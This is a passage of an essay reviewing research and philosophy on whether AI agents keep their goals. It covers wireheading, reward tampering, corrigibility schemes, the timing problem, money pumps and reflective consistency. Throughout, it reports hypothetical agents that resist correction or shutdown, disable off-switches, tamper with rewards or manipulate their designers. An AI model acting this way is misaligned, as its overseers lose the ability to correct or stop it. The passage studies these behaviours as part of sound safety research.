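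Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it likes. They considered four agents:

- A reward-seeking agent makes the box report the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent, whose goal refers only to what it observes, makes the box show it the shortest series of observations that counts as success.
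- A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, makes the box show it something perfectly predictable.
- A knowledge-seeking agent does not keep using the box, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations that it had written itself.

A reward-seeker can start using the box without being certain that it exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will start using the box at the latest when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.6, this threshold is about 71%.

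Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program as well. Under certain conditions, the ideal reward-seeking agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own program intact, because the box gives it full reward for as long as the program survives. Its utility function would be extremely stable, but it would do none of the work its designers built it for.

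Hibbard's remedy is to define utility by the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. In one of his examples, the agent can observe a feature of the environment and scores a point when its action matches that feature at the next step. The feature is predictable three times out of four and otherwise random, so an agent that keeps watching scores (3 × 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875 on average. Inside the delusion box it can only guess, and scores 0.5 on average, so it stays out. Hibbard concedes that this works only while the agent needs to keep watching. In a world without chance, an agent that had learned an accurate model could stop observing without lowering its score.

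*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) points out that the choice of utility function also matters. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's own sensors, so a utility function about the world might give its highest score to a world in which the sensors are stuck at the maximum.

When utility is tied to a model, a fixed formula is not enough for stable values, because the terms in it must also keep their meaning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), while a later model lists the possibilities in the opposite order and writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that takes these numbers as input would now favour the opposite behaviour, even though neither the function nor the world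 had changed. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to protect its model as well as its goal.

### The price of a fixed goal

Theorem 16 is reassuring only if the original goal was good. A realistic agent with a mistaken goal will resist its designers' attempts to correct it, because the correction would make things worse by its current standard. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, note that such an agent could have an incentive to deceive or manipulate the people who might change it. AI researchers call an agent that does not resist correction "corrigible".

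*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares different agents in a small grid world. The designers want an agent that collects diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the error. The agent can also change the rewards itself by standing on certain tiles. An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive, like the hedonistic agent, sets both rewards to their maximum and collects rocks and diamonds. An agent that reasons like the realistic agent avoids the user and the tiles, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores how changes will affect its future actions, like the ignorant agent, has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

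The ignorant agent's indifference leaves it open to bad rewrites, but it also makes the agent safe when its designers want to change its goal. Which design is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the goal or about being unable to change it themselves.

Everitt and colleagues also warn that if an agent's utility function is meant to change as it learns what people want, a realistic agent will prefer to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also stop exploring, since exploring usually lowers the total utility it expects. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adds that an agent's past values can affect how willing it is to learn new ones, and that it may try to manipulate the learning process.

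One way round this is to give the agent a fixed goal of doing what its user really wants, and have it treat the user's instructions as evidence. In the grid world, this agent visits the user as soon as it can. Its final goal never changes, but its beliefs about what the goal requires do. The agent has to interpret the evidence correctly, though, because it will ignore a correction if it wrongly concludes that the correction is uninformative. It might also interrogate the user by force to get more information.

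Others have tried to design goals that make an agent accept correction. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proved that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises its total reward fully corrigible in every environment of a certain class. In these environments the agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero, rewrite its rewards to a very high constant, or earn positive rewards in states that people consider catastrophic. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate utility functions in strict order of priority. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the agent's ordinary task.

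In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) keeps the agent's original goal but changes how the agent uses it. The agent can refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Its reward for each action is the total that the original goal would assign to that action if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward, not later ones.

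For example, suppose a robot has to reach a target and might receive a shutdown request on the way. Under its original goal, the direct route is worth 10 if it refuses the request and 4 if it accepts. A detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 8, so the robot would normally take the direct route and refuse. Under Hudson's scheme, the direct route is worth 10 if it refuses and 10 + δ if it accepts, and the detour is worth at most 8 + δ. The robot therefore takes the direct route and accepts the request if one comes.

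Hudson proved that this method works for nearly any goal that assigns no value to its own preservation, and that the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives. The agent still has no incentive to rewrite its goal itself, so how long the goal lasts depends on the people who can send the agent updates.

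## Is it irrational to give up a goal?

The argument for goal protection assumes that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that a rational agent must do this. They argue that an agent can drop a final goal on purpose, knowing what will follow, without any mistake in its reasoning about means and ends.

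They distinguish two kinds of rationality. An agent is means-rational if it takes suitable means to its ends, and ends-rational if it chooses its ends for good reasons. Marta would be means-irrational if she wanted a clean river, knew that only a lawsuit could stop the factory, but never got round to suing. She would be ends-irrational if she wanted a clean river for no good reason.

Omohundro and Bostrom can appeal only to means-rationality, because they want their argument to cover agents with almost any goal, including counting grains of sand. Ends-rationality would not help them anyway, because an agent that chose its ends for reasons might examine its reasons for counting sand, find them poor and stop.

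Means-rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, which creates a timing problem. The agent can do what a goal requires for as long as it has the goal, and once it drops the goal, the requirement no longer applies. So the agent can give up a goal without ever failing to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

This claim is narrow. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be rational. They do not predict that advanced AI systems will abandon their goals, and they allow that an agent might have other reasons to keep its goals. Gandhi, for instance, may refuse the murder pill because he believes that murder is wrong. But we can't assume that agents with arbitrary goals have such moral beliefs.

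### Marian and the button

Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her Monday and Tuesday. She knows that unless she presses a button on Monday, she will lose this goal by Tuesday and never finish the wall. She spends Monday painting, does not press the button, and on Tuesday leaves the wall half done.

According to Southan and colleagues, Marian is never means-irrational, because she worked on the blue wall on Monday, when she wanted it, and left it unfinished on Tuesday only after she had stopped wanting to finish it.

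Critics reply that Marian went wrong on Monday, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew she would not get one unless she pressed it. Someone who wants to run a marathon on Sunday but gives away her only running shoes on Saturday makes her mistake on Saturday, and Marian's mistake seems similar.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that depriving yourself of something you will need later is normally irrational, but they make an exception when that thing is the goal itself. Unlike the runner, who will still want to run on Sunday and will fail, Marian will no longer have her goal on Tuesday, so she will not fail at anything she wants then.

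The exception is hard to defend, because whether someone is means-irrational depends on what they do about a goal while they have it, not on whether it is achieved. If Marian did everything she could to paint the wall and a flood destroyed it, she would fail without being irrational. If she never picked up a brush and a neighbour painted the wall for her, she would get what she wanted but would still have been irrational.

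The reasoning behind the exception also covers too many cases. Suppose a man who expects to die tonight wants his daughter to inherit his house, and she will inherit it only if he signs a will. He can't be bothered to sign. The failure comes after his death, when he no longer has any goals, so he never fails at a goal while he still has it. Yet he seems plainly irrational. Southan and colleagues could limit the exception to goals that an agent gives up while alive, but they would then need a new reason for it.

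Their position looks better on the wide-scope interpretation of instrumental rationality. On this interpretation, an agent must not intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it without also intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that an agent can resolve this conflict by intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. Giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two options, but dropping the end is a legitimate way to comply.

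An agent that simply stops wanting a blue wall therefore does nothing wrong on the wide-scope interpretation. But Marian keeps her goal for a while after her decision. On Monday evening she still intends to have a blue wall and believes that she must press the button, but does not intend to press it, and the requirement rules out this combination. So the timing problem applies better to an agent that can drop a goal instantly than to Marian.

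Southan and colleagues also look for irrationality at particular moments. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's proposal that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. Suppose Marta intends to write a history of the river. One evening's delay never makes a real difference, so each evening she does something else, and after ten years she has not written a page. If Tenenbaum is right, checking Marian's two days one moment at a time could miss irrationality that spans both days. But Marta's desire to write the book lasts all ten years, while Marian stops wanting a blue wall after one day, so Marta's case does not settle whether Marian is irrational.

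### Two ways of having a goal

The dispute depends largely on what it means to have a goal. Marta wants to finish today's crossword, but only for as long as it interests her. If she loses interest at lunchtime and puts it down, nothing will have gone wrong, even by the standard she had at breakfast. She also wants the river to be clean next year, whether or not she still cares about it then. When she imagines a future in which the river is filthy and she has stopped caring, she now thinks that future is bad.

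The timing argument is correct for goals like solving a crossword, but not for goals like a clean river. If Marian wants a blue wall the way Marta wants a clean river, letting the goal lapse defeats the desire she has on Monday, so she should press the button. If she wants to paint the wall only while she feels like it, she has no reason to press the button.

Southan and colleagues use "goal" for any end that an agent pursues for its own sake, and both kinds fit that definition. Their critics use the word more narrowly, for a standing preference for an outcome, and that preference has to control what the agent does. Some of them doubt that anything weaker counts as a goal. But an argument about every possible intelligent agent can't exclude the weaker kind by definition.

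The two kinds can lead to different choices. If Marian counts blue walls, pressing the button gives her 1 and not pressing gives her 0, so she presses. Now suppose she counts only failures at goals she has at the time of the failure. If she is sure to finish the wall once she has pressed, she expects 0 failures either way, and the slightest inconvenience would stop her from pressing. If there is a 10% chance that she will run out of paint on Tuesday, pressing gives her 0.1 expected failures and not pressing still gives her 0, so she does better to let the goal go. An agent that reasoned like this would drop its goals whenever they became difficult, though Southan and colleagues do not say that any agent reasons this way.

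### Does it help to add up present values?

Defenders of goal protection can describe the river kind of goal mathematically. Let s<sub>k</sub> be the state of the world at time k, and V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>) the value that the agent's present goal assigns to that state. The agent chooses whatever maximises

E[Σ V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>)],

the expected sum over all future times. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model scores the future in this way, apart from their discount factor, and so it usually keeps its goal even though the formula does not mention doing so.

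This is a good answer to the timing problem if the purpose is to predict what such an agent will do. Marian would press the button. Only an extremely shortsighted agent would behave otherwise. Even an agent that looked only two steps ahead would see that changing its goal at the first step could lead it to do the wrong thing at the second.

The argument assumes its conclusion if it is meant as a proof that rational agents must keep their goals. The hedonistic agent in the same model in effect maximises E[Σ V<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>k</sub>)], using the goal it will have at each time. It could be just as skilful at finding means as the agent that follows V<sub>0</sub>. The two agents differ in what they count as success, and skill at finding means doesn't determine which formula an agent should use.

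The better defence is that people are likely to build V<sub>0</sub> agents. A company that wants a machine to finish a month-long project will not want one that is willing to abandon the goal partway through. Humans also seem to be at least roughly like this about the things they care about most. This defence may well be correct, but it is a claim about which machines people will make and needs evidence about those machines, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for minds quite unlike any we know.

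### How often would an agent choose to keep its desires?

Gallow grants the premise that Southan and colleagues question. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, judges the future by her present desires. He asks how likely she is to favour preserving those desires, given that we know nothing about what they are.

In Gallow's simplest case, Sia will end up with one of two prizes, a or b. If she keeps her desires, she will pick whichever prize she likes better. If she changes them, she will pick a. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. Then she never has a reason to change her desires. Half the time she already prefers a, so changing makes no difference. The other half of the time she prefers b, so changing would get her the prize she likes less.

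Sia might also care about whether her desires change. She then has three outcomes to compare:

- keeping her desires and getting a
- keeping her desires and getting b
- changing her desires and getting a

The agent will change her desires only if the outcome of changing them is better than both of the outcomes she could get by keeping them. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep them. If we draw the values of all three outcomes independently from the same distribution, each has a one in three chance of being the highest, so the probability that she keeps her desires is 2/3. If there are ten prizes and changing her desires would commit her to one of them, the probability rises to 10/11.

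Even without any loyalty to her desires, Sia tends to keep them because that leaves her a choice of prizes, and a choice among several is more likely to include the one she wants most. Gallow finds that she will tend to wait for the same reason if she is offered one prize a day and the game ends when she takes one.

In the two-prize case, Sia would change her desires a third of the time, only because she happened to like the outcome in which she changed. Gallow also does not know how common such decisions are. He can assign probabilities to desires, but he sees no natural way to do so for all the decisions an agent might face.

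### What does keeping a goal promote?

Bostrom's reasoning also relies on the idea that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this idea is less clear than it looks. The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this leaves open what that likelihood should be compared with.

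Sharadin shows how hard it is to find one baseline that always works for judging whether an action promotes a goal. Suppose an action promotes a goal only if it makes success more likely than doing nothing would. Artie has applied for a job and will get it if he does nothing more. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it fails this test because it can't make success more likely than it already does.

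Suppose instead that we compare the probability of success just after an action with the probability just before it. Artie, now employed, wants tenure. He has a 95% chance of getting it if he publishes regularly, 75% if he publishes sporadically and 0.1% if he never publishes. The probabilities that he will choose these courses are 88%, 10% and 2%. Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is therefore

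0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

By this baseline, publishing sporadically works against his goal, because it lowers his chance of achieving it from about 91% to 75%. That conclusion is absurd, given how badly he would do if he never published.

Sharadin solves this by comparing actions with each other. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. He then applies this to the claim that nearly any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Acquiring extreme amounts would promote almost any goal compared with acquiring none, but this is alarming only if agents often have to choose between those two. It would be alarming if agents had a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate amounts, but for many goals the extra resources wouldn't help. For example,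 a person who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

Sharadin writes about resources, but we can ask the same question about goals. Marian is more likely to get a blue wall if she presses the button than if she ignores it. But she is no more likely to get one than if she books a reliable decorator for Tuesday, who will paint the wall blue even if she no longer wants that by then. An agent that can delegate its work or build a dependable successor may have little reason to keep the goal itself.

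His objection is weaker here than against the claim about resources. An agent often has to choose between keeping a goal and losing it without a replacement, and for most goals that need further work, keeping the goal is the better option. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a separate difficulty for arguments about self-preservation. Surviving may help an agent achieve one of its goals without serving all its final goals taken together. The same is true of keeping a goal. If Marta also wants, for its own sake, to be a good mother, her concern for the river may help the river but make her less able to achieve what she wants overall.

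### Would a more intelligent agent revise its goals?

Some philosophers think a sufficiently intelligent agent could give up a goal because it came to see that another was better. Wolfhart Totschnig defends a view of this kind in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He argues that a machine with a fixed final goal lacks full autonomy, since it can choose its means but not its ends. A fully autonomous machine would interpret, adopt and drop goals guided by its values, which he places above goals. People might have no control over those values, so choosing a good goal for the machine would not make it safe. Dennis (2020) replied to Totschnig from the standpoint of computer science in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*.

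Dennis agrees that AI systems may well change their utility functions, but mostly because they will reason imperfectly. A perfect model of reality would have to be as complex as reality, so any agent will sometimes predict wrongly and may change its utility function by accident. An agent short of time may also take the first option that is good enough, and one that dislikes risk may turn down the option with the highest expected utility. Dennis thinks such agents might sometimes change their utility functions deliberately.

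Dennis does not accept that a fixed utility function rules out full autonomy. A machine whose highest aim is to serve humanity might make paperclips until it judges that there are enough, then switch to making something else people need. Many people would call it autonomous, although its highest aim never changes.

Paperclips are only an instrumental goal for Dennis's machine, so its final goal is still stable. Totschnig's machine may be similar. Dennis points out that on some of the accounts he considers, an intelligent agent's values cannot change once it has acquired them. In that case the values are what the agent ultimately cares about, and they stay the same while its goals change. On other accounts the values can change too, so we need to know what would guide those changes.

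In a related argument, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon claim in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. People who predict superintelligence mean general intelligence like ours, which includes thinking about what to aim for, but when they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means. A machine that can work out that it would win more games of Go by bribing its opponents could presumably also ask whether it ought to bribe them, and whether winning at Go is worth the trouble. If it can, we should not assume that it will keep an absurd goal.

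Häggström replies that a machine can reflect on its goals without giving them up, because it will compare goals using the criterion it already has, as the paperclip maximiser did when it considered preserving ecosystems.

Müller and Cannon can't use the timing problem to defeat this reply. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality permits an agent to drop its goal, but being permitted to drop it doesn't give the agent a motive to. Müller and Cannon need reflection itself to move the machine towards a better goal. A commenter in the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* doubts that it could, because the commenter thinks reasoning can't create a wholly new desire. In the commenter's view, people who reason about ethics are weighing some of their desires against others, and those desires come ultimately from innate instincts, many of them social.

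If that is right, humans can change their priorities by reflecting because they already have many conflicting desires, and a machine that wanted only paperclips would have nothing to weigh against that desire. Someone who thinks that moral beliefs can motivate by themselves will disagree. Häggström's reply is convincing for a machine that evaluates everything by a single criterion, but it gives no reason to think that a machine with general intelligence must be built that way.

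### What else could keep a goal in place?

If means-rationality does not require constancy, an agent with stable values needs another source of it. The agent's architecture might supply it, or the agent might bind itself, and neither requires emotion. Designers could give the agent the V<sub>0</sub> formula or make it unable to rewrite its goal. Southan and colleagues would say that we learn nothing about rationality from a machine that keeps its goal because it can't change it. They are right, but the goal still lasts. As an example of self-binding, Gallow mentions Ulysses, whose crew tied him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens.

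An agent might also have a preference about its own values. Marta may want the river to be clean and also want to remain someone who cares about it. But she could lose both preferences at once. She would then no longer be failing at anything she wanted, so the timing problem would apply to the pair as it did to the single goal. Adding a third preference to protect the second would not help. A preference of this kind keeps an agent's values stable only if the agent already judges its future by what it wants now.

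People also keep their goals because they are attached to them. Southan and colleagues are discussing a superintelligence that may have no well-being, so that nothing can be good or bad for it. Marta does have well-being. If she stopped caring about the river, she might lose her friends on the committee and feel that her weekends were empty, which gives her a reason to go on caring that has nothing to do with means and ends. But she also loses sleep and money over the river, and if caring made her miserable enough, her well-being would be a reason to accept the hypnotist's offer.

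A deeper attachment would be to the river itself. Someone with this attachment objects now to a future in which the river is filthy and she no longer cares, even if she would be happier in it. Marta's objection may well involve dread or love. A machine that follows the V<sub>0</sub> formula gives the same future a low score and refuses the hypnotist for that reason, whether or not it feels anything.

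## Can consistency under reflection hold values in place?

According to the reflective-consistency account, an agent keeps its values because it has resolved the conflicts among them and finds nothing else it wants to change.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2011), in *Tendencies in Reflective Equilibrium*, imagines asking Bob how long a homeless man should spend in prison for stealing $1,000. Bob says ten years. Later, when he has forgotten the question, he says a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000 should get five. If someone then shows him both answers, he will probably decide he was prejudiced and give the bigger thief the longer sentence.

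In Alexander's explanation, Bob has several tendencies and endorses some more strongly than others. Bob cares more about treating rich and poor alike than about either number, so he changes the numbers. Tendencies that survive this kind of editing are in "reflective equilibrium", and Alexander thinks they are about as close to real preferences as people get. Bob's original answers were steady in the sense that he would have repeated them as long as nobody put them side by side. But Alexander calls them unstable because Bob would choose brain surgery to remove whatever produced them.

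Consistency under reflection can explain stable values only if conflicts among an agent's preferences push it to revise them, and if an agent without such conflicts has no reason to keep revising them.

### What circular preferences cost

Marta needs a boat for collecting water samples. She prefers a kayak to a canoe, a canoe to a dinghy, and a dinghy to a kayak, and she will pay $1 to move from any boat to one she prefers. She owns a kayak when a dealer arrives with three offers:

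1. She pays $1 to swap the kayak for a dinghy.
2. She pays $1 to swap the dinghy for a canoe.
3. She pays $1 to swap the canoe for a kayak.

Marta has a kayak again but is $3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to give the kayak a higher number than the canoe, the canoe a higher number than the dinghy, and the dinghy a higher number than the kayak.

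If Marta knows about all three offers in advance, she can escape. She can see that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would really mean ending up with a kayak and $3 less. She would rather stop at the dinghy, so she pays $1 for it and refuses the rest. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a pump that works even on people who plan ahead. Here, the dealer makes up to three offers and leaves as soon as Marta accepts one:

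1. She can pay $1 and keep the kayak.
2. She can swap the kayak for a canoe, free of charge.
3. She can swap the kayak for a dinghy, free of charge.

Marta would accept the dinghy if she got that far. Since she prefers a canoe to a dinghy, she would accept the canoe at the second offer. So at the first offer she is really choosing between a kayak with $1 less and a canoe. She prefers the kayak and pays, although she could have kept it for nothing by refusing every offer.

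Gustafsson concludes that circular preferences are irrational even for people who will never meet such a dealer, because he thinks rationality can't depend on luck. But luck matters if we want to predict whether an agent will change. Marta may never meet the dealer, or she may refuse to trade. Alexander gives the example of someone who thinks a coin has a 66% chance of landing heads and a 66% chance of landing tails. A bookmaker could offer him one bet on each side, each paying $1 if he wins and costing $2 if he loses, and he would lose $1 overall however the coin landed. Alexander points out that people often turn down such bets, so nobody can exploit them.

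It also isn't obvious that Marta must object to losing $3, since each swap gave her a boat she preferred to the one she had. She could give up her circular preferences because of the overall loss, or accept the loss because of the three improvements.

If Marta does decide to make her preferences consistent, the money pump doesn't determine which one she should change. Reversing any one of the three would break the circle, and her favourite boat would then be the kayak, the canoe or the dinghy, depending on which preference she reversed. Removing the conflict therefore changes her values, and the result depends on which preference she is most willing to give up.

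### What the utility theorem proves

People who write about AI often go from money pumps to the conclusion that an advanced agent will act as if it had a utility function. The best-known theorem they cite is by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, lists its four axioms:

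- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, for any probability p between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of Z to both sides makes no difference.
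- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse than Y.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u exists such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected u. The function's scale is arbitrary. Marta's numbers for a clean, half-clean and filthy river were 10, 4 and 0. Multiplying each by 10 and adding 10 gives 110, 50 and 10. Suing the factory is then worth 60 and settling 50, so she still sues.

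Some violations of the axioms look reasonable. Gustafsson describes someone who violates continuity by preferring two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but refusing any risk of death for the second bar. He offers money pumps for the other three axioms, but for continuity he has only something close to one, in which the person would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small the risk.

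The theorem is about a single set of preferences. It does not cover losing money or keeping the same preferences over time.

### Coherent every day, but different every day

Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible on Monday, as many thumbtacks as possible on Tuesday and as many staples as possible on Wednesday. Its preferences satisfy all four axioms each day, so they are always coherent, but its values change daily. Similarly, if researchers found that a language model's choices were perfectly coherent today, they still wouldn't know whether it would have the same preferences next month.

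Gustafsson's pumps do not count against this machine, because he assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same while the dealer makes the offers. To show that changing preferences are costly, we need a money pump in which the preferences change between trades. Suppose a machine wants paperclips on odd days and thumbtacks on even days, and starts with a box of thumbtacks. On the first day it pays $1 to swap them for paperclips, and on the second day it pays $1 to swap them back. After thirty days it has the same box of thumbtacks and is $30 poorer.

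An agent can pay to swap back and forth without its values changing. Someone who likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays might pay $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday, and be happy with every swap. On Monday, this person already wants to wear green on Saturday. But on a paperclip day, the machine wants to have paperclips the next day too, and it would pay to prevent the next swap.

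Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, discusses a human example from Parfit. A 20-year-old Russian nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows that he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a binding contract now to give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes. He wants to sign at 20 and to donate to the right at 60, regardless of what he does at the other age. The two donations cancel out, so he spends the whole inheritance and achieves nothing. At both ages, he would prefer making neither donation to making both.

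Hedden does not think this makes the nobleman irrational. He compares the young man and the old man to the two suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, who each do what is best for themselves but both end up worse off. In Hedden's view, people can choose only among the decisions open to them at the time, so rationality applies to each decision and not to the whole sequence. His argument rests on time-slice rationality, the view that no fundamental rule of rationality applies across time, which Doody discusses in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?* The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls cases like the nobleman's dynamic choice problems, in which a series of choices serves someone badly although each looks sensible. *Time consistency and stationarity*, on the logic of choices over time, describes unchanging basic preferences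 as "hardly a requirement of rationality".

Even if Hedden is wrong, the nobleman's loss gives him no reason to remain a leftist. At 20, he would do best to sign a contract that also banned the later donation. The contract would control his money at 60 but leave his opinions free to change. He would want it only because, at 20, he judges what happens when he is 60 by the values he holds at 20. So a money pump across time gives an agent a reason to resist change only if the agent already judges its future by its present values, which is the main premise of the goal-protection argument.

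### Must an incoherent agent lose something?

Thornley questions an earlier step. Many writers claim that there are "coherence theorems", which prove that an agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy unless it can be described as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. They conclude that an advanced AI will maximise expected utility, since it presumably won't throw away things it values.

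Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar results do not concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which use bets like those on Alexander's coin, apply to an agent's beliefs and put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro, who overlooked completeness.

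An agent has incomplete preferences if it can't rank two options and isn't indifferent between them either. Suppose a collector can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If she still can't choose after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

This gap might seem to let a dealer exploit her. If she has the egg and he offers her the album for it, she may accept, because she doesn't prefer the egg. If he then offers the egg back for $1, she may accept again, because she doesn't prefer the album to the egg with a dollar less. She would then have the egg she started with and $1 less.

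But she doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley suggests that she never choose something worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg for free, she will not buy it back. He argues that this policy protects her from every money pump that exploits the gaps in her preferences, and never makes her act against those preferences, as long as they are transitive and she knows what offers are coming.

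To see why, suppose the policy ruled out B because she had already turned down a better option, A, and that this forced her to take C, which she likes even less than B. She would then also like C less than A, so giving up A could only get her something worse. If she had looked ahead, she would never have given it up.

Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for such agents. In the collector's case, the dealer would make these offers, and leave as soon as she accepted one:

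1. She can keep the egg by paying $1.
2. She can keep the egg by paying $2.
3. She can swap the egg for the album.
4. She can swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer she might accept or refuse. A cautious collector would therefore accept the free album at the third offer, to avoid the risk of paying $1 for it later. That means her choice at the second offer would be between the egg with $2 less and the album, and again she might choose either. She pays $1 at the start to avoid the risk of paying $2. Thornley's policy would prevent this, because she could refuse the first offer knowing that she would never accept a worse version of it later.

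Gustafsson objects that such policies give weight to options that no longer exist. Once the collector has turned down the free album, it is gone, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in then taking the album with $1 less. He may be right about what rationality requires. But Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and an agent can follow a useful policy even if rationality doesn't require it.

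In the comments on Thornley's essay, a critic objects that every theorem has assumptions and offers a small coherence theorem. The theorem describes an agent by how much the agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no round trip ever costs the agent money, it can't have circular preferences. Thornley replies that this rules out circular preferences but doesn't establish that the agent has a utility function. The critic admits that the theorem assumes completeness and that the agent's preferences don't depend on time. The critic also agrees that there are no coherence theorems as Thornley defines them, and says that anyone arguing for AI risk also has to show why an AI would have goals at all.

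Others argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences would benefit from making commitments that fill them. This may be true of an agent that refuses a trade only when the new option is worse than what it currently has. An agent that follows Thornley's policy is already safe and has no such reason to change.

The collector could keep the gap in her preferences for life without losing money, while the machine that wants something new every day has complete preferences. Full coherence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for stable values.

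### Many sets of values endorse themselves

Once an agent has resolved the conflicts among its values, reflection may well leave those values unchanged, but this is true of many different sets of values. In *Reflectively Consistent Degree of Freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives that name to any feature of a self-modifying AI that can take several forms, each of which the AI would want to keep if it had it. For example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people, and a paperclip maximiser would likewise resist any change that made it stop valuing paperclips.

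Yudkowsky contrasts these features with faults that an improving AI would repair by itself. A machine that loses at poker, misunderstands general relativity or crashes when it sees a picture of a dolphin has a reason to fix the problem, because it hinders almost any goal the machine might have. Wanting paperclips instead of human flourishing does not hinder making paperclips, so a machine with this goal could learn all of physics without finding a mistake in its goal to correct.

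The same may be true of how an agent makes decisions and of its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence. For example, some priors leave an agent open to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $5 and threatens an unimaginably large harm if the agent refuses. The agent thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but pays because the harm would be so large. People may regard this as a bug, but an agent with such a prior would build copies of itself that also paid.

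In a comment on Yudkowsky's entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agrees that such features won't correct themselves, but he doesn't think designers must get every one of them right in advance. They could build a system that defers to human judgment, including the judgments people would make after reflection. That system might then replace its first decision theory or prior with one that people endorse. It would still need one stable value, its willingness to defer.

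Many different sets of values are ones an agent would endorse on reflection, so an agent doesn't need one particular set to be stable. But this also means that reflection won't bring lost values back. Reflective consistency is more like a level table than a bowl, because a marble pushed across a table comes to rest in a new place instead of rolling back. If training turned a paperclip maximiser into a thumbtack maximiser, the machine would examine its new goal, find no conflict and defend that goal.

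### Can an agent trust a copy of itself?

An agent that wants to preserve its values also needs to know which changes would preserve them. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied "tiling agents", which approve building agents very similar to themselves. Those agents approve others in turn, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that even an agent with a perfectly clear goal can have trouble approving a copy of itself.

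Suppose a machine controls the sluice gates on Marta's river. It acts only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action will not flood the town. It would like to build a faster successor that has the same goal, uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. It runs into trouble as follows:

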